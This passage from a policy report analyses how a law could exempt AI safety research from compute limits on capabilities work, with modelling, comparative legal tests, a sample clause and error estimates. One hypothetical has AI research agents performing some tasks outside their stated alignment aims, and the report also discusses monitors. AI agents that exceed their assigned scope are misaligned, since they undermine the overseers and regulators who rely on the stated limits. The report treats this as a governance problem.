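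Gan assumes that capabilities research normally gets 50% of a company's compute. The August proposal would leave it 5%. Safety research would also produce some spillover, which Gan sets in some scenarios at 0.2 units of capabilities research for each unit of safety research. At that rate, a 25% safety share would add the equivalent of another 5 percentage points of capabilities research, the same allowance the AI Futures Project made in its own forecast. The auditors might also miss capabilities work that uses 10% of the company's compute, perhaps because the company had recorded it as serving customers.

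| What advances capabilities | Calculation | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| Normal 50% share | √(50/50) | 100% |
| Permitted 5% share | √(5/50) | 32% |
| Permitted share and 5 points of spillover | √(10/50) | 45% |
| The same, and 10 points of mislabelled work | √(20/50) | 63% |

The combined figures are illustrative, not Gan's findings. Gan's full formula also counts spillover from the safety research companies already do, which would change the 45% to 44%. If the company had hidden the 10 points in its safety share, less real safety research would remain to produce spillover, and the last figure would be 60%.

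Because the pace of research depends on the square root of the permitted share, small errors matter more when that share is small. Adding 5 percentage points to a 50% share would speed up research by about 5%, but adding them to a 5% share would speed it up by 41%. With all the errors in the table, a limit meant to cut the pace by two-thirds would cut it by just over one-third.

The exponent is also uncertain. If it were 0.3, even a perfectly enforced 5% share would slow research only to half its normal pace, while an exponent of 1 would slow it to 10%. Gan tests both values but cannot say which is closer to the truth.

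Gan's own results on spillover instead measure how well a regulator can choose fixed shares before knowing how safety research works. The regulator must choose shares that keep customers' losses and the delay to AI within fixed limits under all 13 possibilities. In the ten without spillover, catastrophe risk was at most 0.28 percentage points higher than under the best choice made with full knowledge. With spillover, it could be 5.9 points higher under the main budget for customers' losses. Learning whether spillover existed would eliminate that gap, but learning whether safety research was unproductive would not reduce it.

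This happens mostly because, if safety research also speeds up AI, customers get better models sooner and lose less, so the regulator could have reserved more compute for safety. The direct harm from spillover was small in this case. With the same shares, it raised the risk of catastrophe from 58.05% to 58.68%, but those shares left capabilities research with its full 50%, so spillover added little to it. The risk would be far more sensitive to spillover under a law that cut the capabilities share to 5%.

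Applying the model to Anthropic's 2026 accounts, Gan also concludes that the extra safety compute should come from capabilities research, not from customers, which agrees with the August proposal. A different estimate of the company's research share could reverse this conclusion.

Gan favours devoting much of the compute to safety research early, because early knowledge reduces all later risk. If the compute for safety is taken from customers, the best plan in Gan's model starts with more than a third of compute in safety research. The AI Futures Project would start with 5%. The two proposals are compatible if the 5% trial comes before AI starts to automate most research, which is when Gan's model begins. The model also assumes that regulators can monitor all compute and enforce how it is used, and the trial would help test whether they can.

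### A ceiling on risk

Ideally, the AI Futures Project would have the government regulate the risk of catastrophe directly. The government would appoint several outside organisations and give their staff the same access as a company's employees. Each organisation would estimate the chance that the company's work over a coming period would lead to an irreversible takeover by AI. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates, which the company would have to keep below a ceiling, such as 1% a month.

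That figure comes from an example in which the AI Futures Project supposes that AI would take 18 months at full speed to go from automating all programming to outperforming top human experts at nearly everything, with a 75% risk of takeover. The group thinks regulation might reduce that risk to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months would together run a risk of about 42%. The group admits that this is an enormous risk to allow, and contrasts it with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Gan treats the 75% as the upper end of a range and notes that surveys of AI risk report medians of 5 to 10%.

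A ceiling would make the legal distinction between safety and capabilities research unnecessary. The assessors would consider the honesty experiment's effects on both deception and programming ability, and ask whether the company was more dangerous overall. A company could continue capabilities research if it had good evidence of safety. It would also have a reason to withdraw a model that misbehaved, or to use a safer method that cost ten times as much.

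But nobody has an established way to produce these estimates. METR's existing report on the companies' risks contains no numerical estimates. Companies would press the assessors for lower figures, and a government could use a subjective estimate to punish a company it disliked. Fixed shares of compute are cruder, but everyone can see whether the same percentages apply to every company.

A monthly ceiling might also reward the wrong safety research, because it gives a company a strong reason to monitor its current models but much less reason to pay for alignment work that may take years to help. A regulator could still require a minimum share of compute for that work alongside the ceiling, but would then have to decide again which projects qualified.

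## Drafting an exemption and testing it on seven projects

A regulator deciding which projects qualify as safety research can borrow from existing rules and current proposals. The table compares eleven of them.

| Rule or proposal | Test | Who decides | When | Actual or possible abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 pathogen rules, vaccine exclusion | Activity | Funding agency | Before funding | Risky work could pass as vaccine work |
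| 2026 pathogen policy | Effect | Researchers, then a review body | Before and during the work | Researchers could understate the danger |
| Export exclusion for fundamental research | Openness | Researchers | Before sharing results | A company could promise to publish, then refuse |
| Export carve-outs for security flaws | Purpose and recipient | Exporter | Before sending | The recipient could tell its government |
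| Whaling convention | Purpose | The whalers' government, later a court | Before the hunt, then years afterwards | Japan set catches its research did not justify |
| EU AI Act, scientific research | Purpose | Developer, then regulators | Before release | A firm could build a product in a research unit |
| New York's RAISE Act | Actor | University, then the state | No advance review | A company could fund a university laboratory |
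| Justice Department policy on security research | Purpose, conduct and use of results | Prosecutors | After the test | A hacker could claim good faith |
| Carve-outs in MIRI's draft treaty | Activity and safety | Technical body | Before training | The US or China could veto a rival's project |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Purpose | Anthropic | At each use | Staff could label any task "safety" |
| Safety share proposed by the AI Futures Project | Openness | Auditors | After publication | A company could publish methods only it can use |

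In seven of the eleven, whoever wants the exemption makes the first decision about whether they qualify. This is quick and cheap, but it leaves few records of mistakes, so most of the abuses in the last column are possible rather than documented.

In Britain, companies get tax relief for research and development, so they have a reason to describe ordinary work as research. *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024), a report by the tax authority, HMRC, gives the example of a restaurant whose adviser persuades it to claim for developing recipes. HMRC inspected a random sample of claims for 2021–22 and found that about half of those from small and medium-sized companies were at least partly wrong, and about 30% were entirely wrong.

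Across companies of all sizes, error and fraud accounted for 17.6% of the £7.6 billion claimed. HMRC then made companies name an officer responsible for each claim and describe the work, which about half had not done before. It also increased its claim-checking staff from about 100 to more than 500. The loss to error and fraud for 2023–24 was 6.4%, according to *HMRC Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) by the tax consultancy ABGI UK.

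These figures include honest mistakes, and a tax claim is not much like a training run. But the figures suggest that a research label is unreliable when nobody has to provide evidence for it, and that ordinary enforcement helps a lot.

### Seven projects under five tests

The next table applies the five legal tests to seven invented projects. Here the activity test covers only interpretability, capability evaluation, monitoring, and training a model to refuse harmful requests. The actor test covers universities and non-profits, and the openness test requires full publication within 60 days. "Yes" means the project is exempt.

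| Project | Purpose | Activity | Effect | Actor | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A university studies features (internal patterns that represent ideas) in a released model | Yes: it aims to detect lies | Yes: interpretability | Yes: it changes no model | Yes: university | Yes: it will publish |
| A company's interpretability result suggests a cheaper architecture | Yes, until engineers build it | Yes, until engineers build it | No, once the saving is foreseeable | No: company | Only if it gives the idea away |
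| A company uses people's preferences to make a model safer and more useful | Unclear: two main aims | Partly: only refusals are listed | Probably not: users get a better model | No: company | Only if it publishes its training data |
| A non-profit trains a model on hacking tasks for elicitation | Yes: it measures a danger | Yes: evaluation | No: the model becomes a better hacker | Yes: non-profit | No: full publication would help criminals |
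| A start-up trains a small model to lie in order to test lie detectors | Yes: it studies deception | No: not on the list | Yes: the model is small and worse | No: company | Yes: it will publish |
| A company's AI agents automate alignment research | Yes, if they keep to their assignments | Unclear: it depends on each task | Probably not: their tools speed up other research | No: company | No: it wants to keep the tools secret |
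| A company's better monitor lets it deploy a stronger model | Yes: it catches dangerous actions | Yes: monitoring | Unclear: the monitor adds no ability itself | No: company | No: attackers could study the monitor |

Only the university's study is exempt under every test. The actor test does worst on the projects where the danger is easiest to see, because it exempts the non-profit that creates an AI skilled at hacking but not the start-up with the small model that lies. The activity test also denies the start-up an exemption, but only because its kind of work isn't on the list, which is easy to fix.

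The monitor is a harder case because it gives the stronger model no new abilities but lets the company use a model it had been keeping back. If the law counted this as a capability gain, almost any successful safety work would be suspect, because companies do more with systems they trust. It would be better to exempt the monitor and regulate the deployment separately. Regulating the deployment matters most if the company plans to use the stronger model to design its successor.

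### Why the wording will miss some cases

Each test relies on a proxy, something an inspector can observe that stands in for what the law is meant to control. LawAI illustrates how a proxy can fit its purpose poorly with an example from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, a rule against vehicles in a park. If the purpose is to protect visitors from diesel fumes, the rule is overinclusive because it also bans electric cars. If the purpose is to prevent loud music, it is underinclusive because people can still carry in speakers. An imperfect proxy may still be worth using. A speed limit of 55 is easier to obey and enforce than an instruction to drive safely, even though driving at 60 is sometimes safe.

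New technology makes proxies fail faster. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a LawAI article, describes a 1992 American law that put royalties on devices for making digital copies of music. Congress expected people to use digital tape recorders, and its definition of a music recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, which copied music from a computer, a court found that the law did not cover the player. The law was obsolete in less than six years. A list of safety activities written in 2026 could become outdated much sooner.

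People can also exploit gaps in a rule's wording. A 1967 treaty banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit", but the ban did not cover a Soviet missile designed to strike before completing one circuit of the Earth. Similarly, a company could end a training run just below a compute limit.

British tax law counters such tactics with a general anti-abuse rule, which can apply even to a scheme that follows the wording of every other rule. HMRC's *General anti-abuse rule (GAAR) guidance* (2020) explains that the rule applies if, judged objectively, getting a tax advantage was a main purpose of the scheme, and the scheme was abusive. To prove abuse, HMRC must meet the "double reasonableness" test by showing that the scheme "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". The rule therefore doesn't cover a scheme that some reasonable people would defend, even if others would object.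 Signs of abuse include contrived steps and an attempt to exploit shortcomings in the rules.

HMRC can examine either part of a scheme or the whole of it, so a taxpayer cannot hide a scheme inside a genuine business deal. The same power would help an AI regulator if a developer attached a small honesty study to a huge commercial training run, or split one large project into ten.

### A sample clause

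LawAI lists several choices in designing an exemption process, including what evidence to require, who decides, how long an exemption lasts and how quickly it takes effect. The clause below is one way to make these choices for a law whose section 8 restricts every AI research project above a certain size. Its numbers are only examples.

> **Section 9. Safety research**
>
> (1) *Scope.* Section 8 restricts AI research projects that use more than 10²³ operations to train or run models. It does not apply to a project that meets the conditions in this section. Rules on security, containment and liability still apply.
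>
> (2) *Exempt activities.* The project must consist mainly of interpretability, monitoring, capability evaluation, training a model to be honest or to refuse harmful requests, or building a deliberately flawed model to study the flaw. Capability evaluation includes any training that elicitation requires.
>
> (3) *Compute cap.* The project may use up to 10²⁵ operations. The regulator may count related projects as one. A developer may devote no more than 20% of its compute to exempt projects in any month.
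>
> (4) *Stated aims.* Before starting, the developer must file a plan that gives the project's safety aims, methods and end date, the largest capability gain it expects, and the tests that will measure the gain. The project's design, size and conduct must be reasonable in relation to its safety aims. Expected revenue cannot justify them.
>
> (5) *Publication or audit.* Within 60 days of finishing, the developer must publish the project's methods, code and results or give them in full to an independent auditor. Auditors may inspect the project at any time.
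>
> (6) *Unexpected results.* If a gain exceeds the plan, or the project yields an unplanned way to make AI cheaper to train or run, the developer must stop the work concerned and notify the regulator within 24 hours. The regulator must decide within 14 days whether the work may resume. Nobody commits an offence by obtaining a result that they report on time.
>
> (7) *Use in frontier training.* A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁵ operations in total. Outside the project, no developer may use the results of an exempt project, or of a project too small for section 8, to train, develop or release a frontier model until the regulator approves that use. The regulator must approve a use whose safety benefit outweighs the risk from added capability.
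>
> (8) *Advance rulings.* A developer may ask whether a planned project qualifies. The regulator must answer within 14 days, with reasons, and the developer may appeal to a court. The regulator may withdraw a mistaken ruling, but may not punish work that relied on it if the developer disclosed all relevant facts and did not materially change the project.
>
> (9) *Burden of proof.* The developer must prove that the project qualifies. Before imposing a fine, the regulator must prove that no reasonable expert could have thought it qualified.
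>
> (10) *Penalties.* If a project does not qualify, the developer must stop it and may not use its results. The regulator may fine the developer up to 5% of annual revenue, subject to subsection (9). Anyone who knowingly hides a result or falsifies a record commits an offence.
>
> (11) *Review and expiry.* Every six months the regulator must inspect a random sample of exempt projects and publish the errors it finds. It may then change the figures in subsections (1), (3) and (7) by up to a factor of ten from their original values. This section expires after two years, but projects already under way may continue for six months.

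### What each part does

The scope restricts any large project that doesn't qualify for the exemption, which avoids having to define capabilities research. A company therefore gains nothing by giving its work a neutral name. Ten thousand H100 chips would take about three hours to reach the lower limit and about 12 days to reach the cap, so most small experiments could start without a plan or a ruling.

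Both figures will go out of date. In 1991 the United States restricted exports of computers that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. As ordinary computers improved, officials raised the limit six times, to 85 billion by the end of 2000. By then, buyers could link cheap machines into clusters more powerful than most supercomputers, yet limits of this kind stayed in force until 2006. An AI limit may instead have to fall as training becomes more efficient. Subsection (11) allows quick changes but limits their size, as LawAI recommends, so that a law about frontier models does not gradually spread to every chatbot.

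The list of activities includes elicitation training and deliberately flawed models because the simpler list mishandled or left doubts about both. A project on the list must still pass the reasonableness test, which comes from the whaling judgment. Because revenue is excluded as a reason, a company can't defend an oversized run by pointing to what it could sell afterwards.

The clause makes publication optional because some safety results are dangerous to publish. It also never forbids publication, which avoids the most serious free-speech problem that *Governing AI R&D* identifies in American law. A company can keep its secrets by choosing an audit instead, but then someone has to judge the work.

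The rule on unexpected results follows the pathogen policy of 2026, with added protection for people who report on time. The approval rule in subsection (7) deals with the company whose interpretability result suggested a cheaper architecture. Its researchers could finish and even publish their study, but neither they nor a rival could use the architecture in a frontier model without permission. This would work much like the approved list in MIRI's treaty. The rule would give the regulator a lot of work, because it also covers useful results from small projects.

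Advance rulings are common in tax and export law, but companies do not always like them. *R&D tax relief advance clearances*, by the accountancy firm BDO, reports only about 80 applications to Britain's original scheme in 2023/24, when HMRC received about 61,000 claims for the relief. The scheme was open only to smaller companies claiming for the first time. In HMRC's *Research and development tax relief advance clearances* (2025), companies and advisers complained of long delays and of caseworkers who lacked the technical knowledge to judge research. Some thought applying would invite an investigation.

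HMRC began a more flexible pilot in May 2026. Under *Apply for targeted advance assurance on up to 2 areas*, a company can ask one question about one project, such as whether the project counts as research, and should get an answer within 40 days. The company cannot appeal against a refusal or ask again, though it can still claim the relief. An AI company that is refused a ruling might have to abandon its project, so the sample clause allows an appeal.

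American export officials are faster. *§ 750.2 Processing of Classification Requests and Advisory Opinions* gives the Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS, 14 days to classify a product. But if a company asks whether it would probably get a licence, BIS's answer is not binding, so it would give little assurance to a company about to commit ten thousand chips.

Tax law gives more protection to people who rely on a ruling. In February the IRS (2026), the American tax agency, revoked a ruling it had given a taxpayer in 2019, but only for the future. It generally protects a taxpayer who relied in good faith on a ruling about a proposed transaction, provided the law and the facts have not changed. An AI regulator needs to stop dangerous work immediately, even if its own ruling allowed the work to start, so the sample clause protects the company from punishment but not from an order to stop.

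*Governing AI R&D* also advises regulators to state exactly what a company is entitled to do and from what date, to avoid disputes about fair procedure. A written ruling can specify both. The larger problem it raises is that agencies may be too slow for AI. A 14-day deadline will not help if the regulator has nobody qualified to read the application.

The burden of proof is split between the company, because it has the evidence, and the regulator, because a large fine should require more than an honest disagreement. HMRC, the UK tax authority, must prove abuse in every case under its general anti-abuse rule. Putting the whole burden on the regulator here would be too generous to companies, since unpaid tax can be recovered later but a discovery can't be undone.

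Expiry forces the legislature to look at the results, but if the exemption lapsed while section 8 stayed in force, most large safety projects would have to stop. The extra six months give legislators some time to fix an accidental lapse.

### Two projects under the clause

The company that wants to make its model safer and more useful plans to use 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is under the cap. It says it aims to halve the rate at which the model helps with requests for weapons. It expects programming scores to rise by no more than two percentage points, and it will ask users to compare the old and new models.

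The auditor finds that 400,000 of the 500,000 rated answers in the training data are business letters and computer code. The company explains that a model trained only on refusals starts refusing harmless requests. This is a sensible reason to include some ordinary answers, but the company's own pilot needed only one for each dangerous request. The auditor therefore accepts 100,000 ordinary answers, and the company removes the other 300,000.

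Two weeks into training, programming scores have risen by four points. The company stops and reports this the same day. The review finds that raters had rewarded code that ran correctly, so the company replaces those examples and returns to an earlier copy of the model. The final model meets the safety aim, with a two-point gain in programming scores. The regulator still has to decide whether that trade-off is good enough for a commercial release. The clause has no formula for this, and the regulator could rule against the company even though it followed every rule.

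The company with AI agents is harder to regulate. It wants a thousand agents to design, run and analyse alignment experiments for three months, using 8 × 10²⁴ operations in total. The company cannot list the experiments in its plan because the agents will choose them. The regulator could reasonably limit its advance ruling to a few research questions and require the company to log every task.

In the third week, the agents write software that runs experiments 30% faster. This is an unplanned way to make AI cheaper to train, so the company must report it, and its capabilities researchers cannot use the software on frontier models without approval. Later an auditor checks a random 200 of the agents' 40,000 tasks and finds 12 that improved a training method unrelated to the stated aims. That is 6%, or about 2,400 tasks if the sample is typical. With a sample this small, the true share could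 easily be between 3% and 10%.

The regulator can stop those tasks and forbid the company to use their results, but it has no good way to remove what the company's staff have learned about managing a thousand AI researchers. That skill would be just as useful for speeding up capabilities research once the restrictions ended. The company's best defence of such a project is that alignment research needs this help urgently. The limits on compute would probably do more than the list of activities to reduce the risk to capabilities restrictions.

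### How many mistakes to expect

Suppose companies submit 100 applications, of which 20 are disguised capabilities work, and reviewers judge each kind correctly 90% of the time. Reviewers would wrongly pass two of the 20 disguised projects and wrongly block eight of the 80 genuine safety projects. If the exemption attracts more disguised work and 50 of the 100 applications are disguised, the same reviewers would pass five disguised projects and block five genuine ones.

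| | 20 disguised, 80 genuine | 50 disguised, 50 genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised projects passed | 2 | 5 |
| Genuine projects blocked | 8 | 5 |
| All projects passed | 74 | 50 |
| Disguised share of passed projects | 2.7% | 10% |

The share of exempt projects that should not be exempt nearly quadruples, but a regulator that reported only its accuracy would not reveal this, because the total number of mistakes stays at ten. To exempt only two disguised projects again in the second case, the reviewers would have to catch 96% of them. They could try being stricter, but would probably also block more genuine work.

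Nobody knows whether reviewers could reach 90%. The regulator could find out by mixing invented applications, whose correct answers it knows, in with the real ones, and by inspecting a random sample of exempt projects, as HMRC does with tax claims. Regular checks would also show whether companies were learning to fool the reviewers. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recommends something similar for AI oversight in general, because measures tend to become less reliable once people have a reason to beat them.

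Repeat applications would make a disguised project more likely to pass. If a company could submit the same project to five independent reviews, each with a 10% chance of passing it, the chance of at least one pass would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Real reviews would not be fully independent, since a second reviewer could read the first one's reasons. To make sure reviewers can do this, the regulator should keep every refusal on file and treat a renamed project as the same project.

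These counts weight every project equally. A disguised project capped at 10²⁵ operations would usually do less harm than one with no cap, though a small experiment can still produce a very valuable idea.

### Whether to give up on classification

The strongest argument against the clause is that companies will get around any wording when a better model is worth billions. The law could instead limit compute or risk and let companies choose their own research within the limit. The tax figures give the argument some support. According to ABGI UK, HMRC projects that fraud and error will take about 5.3% of research relief in both 2024–25 and 2025–26, with no further fall. The consultancy suggests that obvious abuses are easier to remove than claims that depend on technical judgement. Even after the reforms, Britain's public auditor, the NAO, qualified its opinion on HMRC's 2025–26 accounts, partly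 because of fraud and error in the relief. A government can tolerate losing 5% of a tax relief, but a single capabilities project disguised as safety research might produce the advance that the law was meant to prevent.

However, the alternatives also rely on proxies. The AI Futures Project's simplest option is a temporary pause in which companies use all their compute to serve customers, which leaves no research exemption to abuse. But the group expects that companies might generate training data before the pause to use afterwards, and that engineers would keep making models cheaper to run. The pause would also stop any safety research that needed the companies' chips. The group would like to reserve some compute for that research if possible, but that would again require telling it apart from capabilities research.

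A compute limit also weakens over time. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* notes that the cost of training a simple image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. A limit on risk would come closest to the law's purpose, but regulators still have no established way to measure risk.

The value of an exemption depends largely on how long the restriction lasts. During a pause of a few weeks, safety researchers could analyse existing results and would lose little, so a legislature could reasonably leave the exemption out. Over several years, they would lose a great deal. A longer-lasting law should use compute limits to keep mistakes small and a clause like this one to determine which research is allowed within those limits.

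A legislature can use the error figures to judge when to abandon the clause. In the first case, reviewers pass 72 genuine projects and two disguised ones, or 36 genuine projects for each disguised one. If half the applications were disguised, the ratio would be nine to one, and if 80 of the 100 were, it would be about two to one. The exemption would then be worth keeping only if a typical disguised project did less harm than two genuine ones did good. If the random samples showed the disguised share rising toward that level, the legislature should let the exemption expire and replace it with a simple cap on all research compute.
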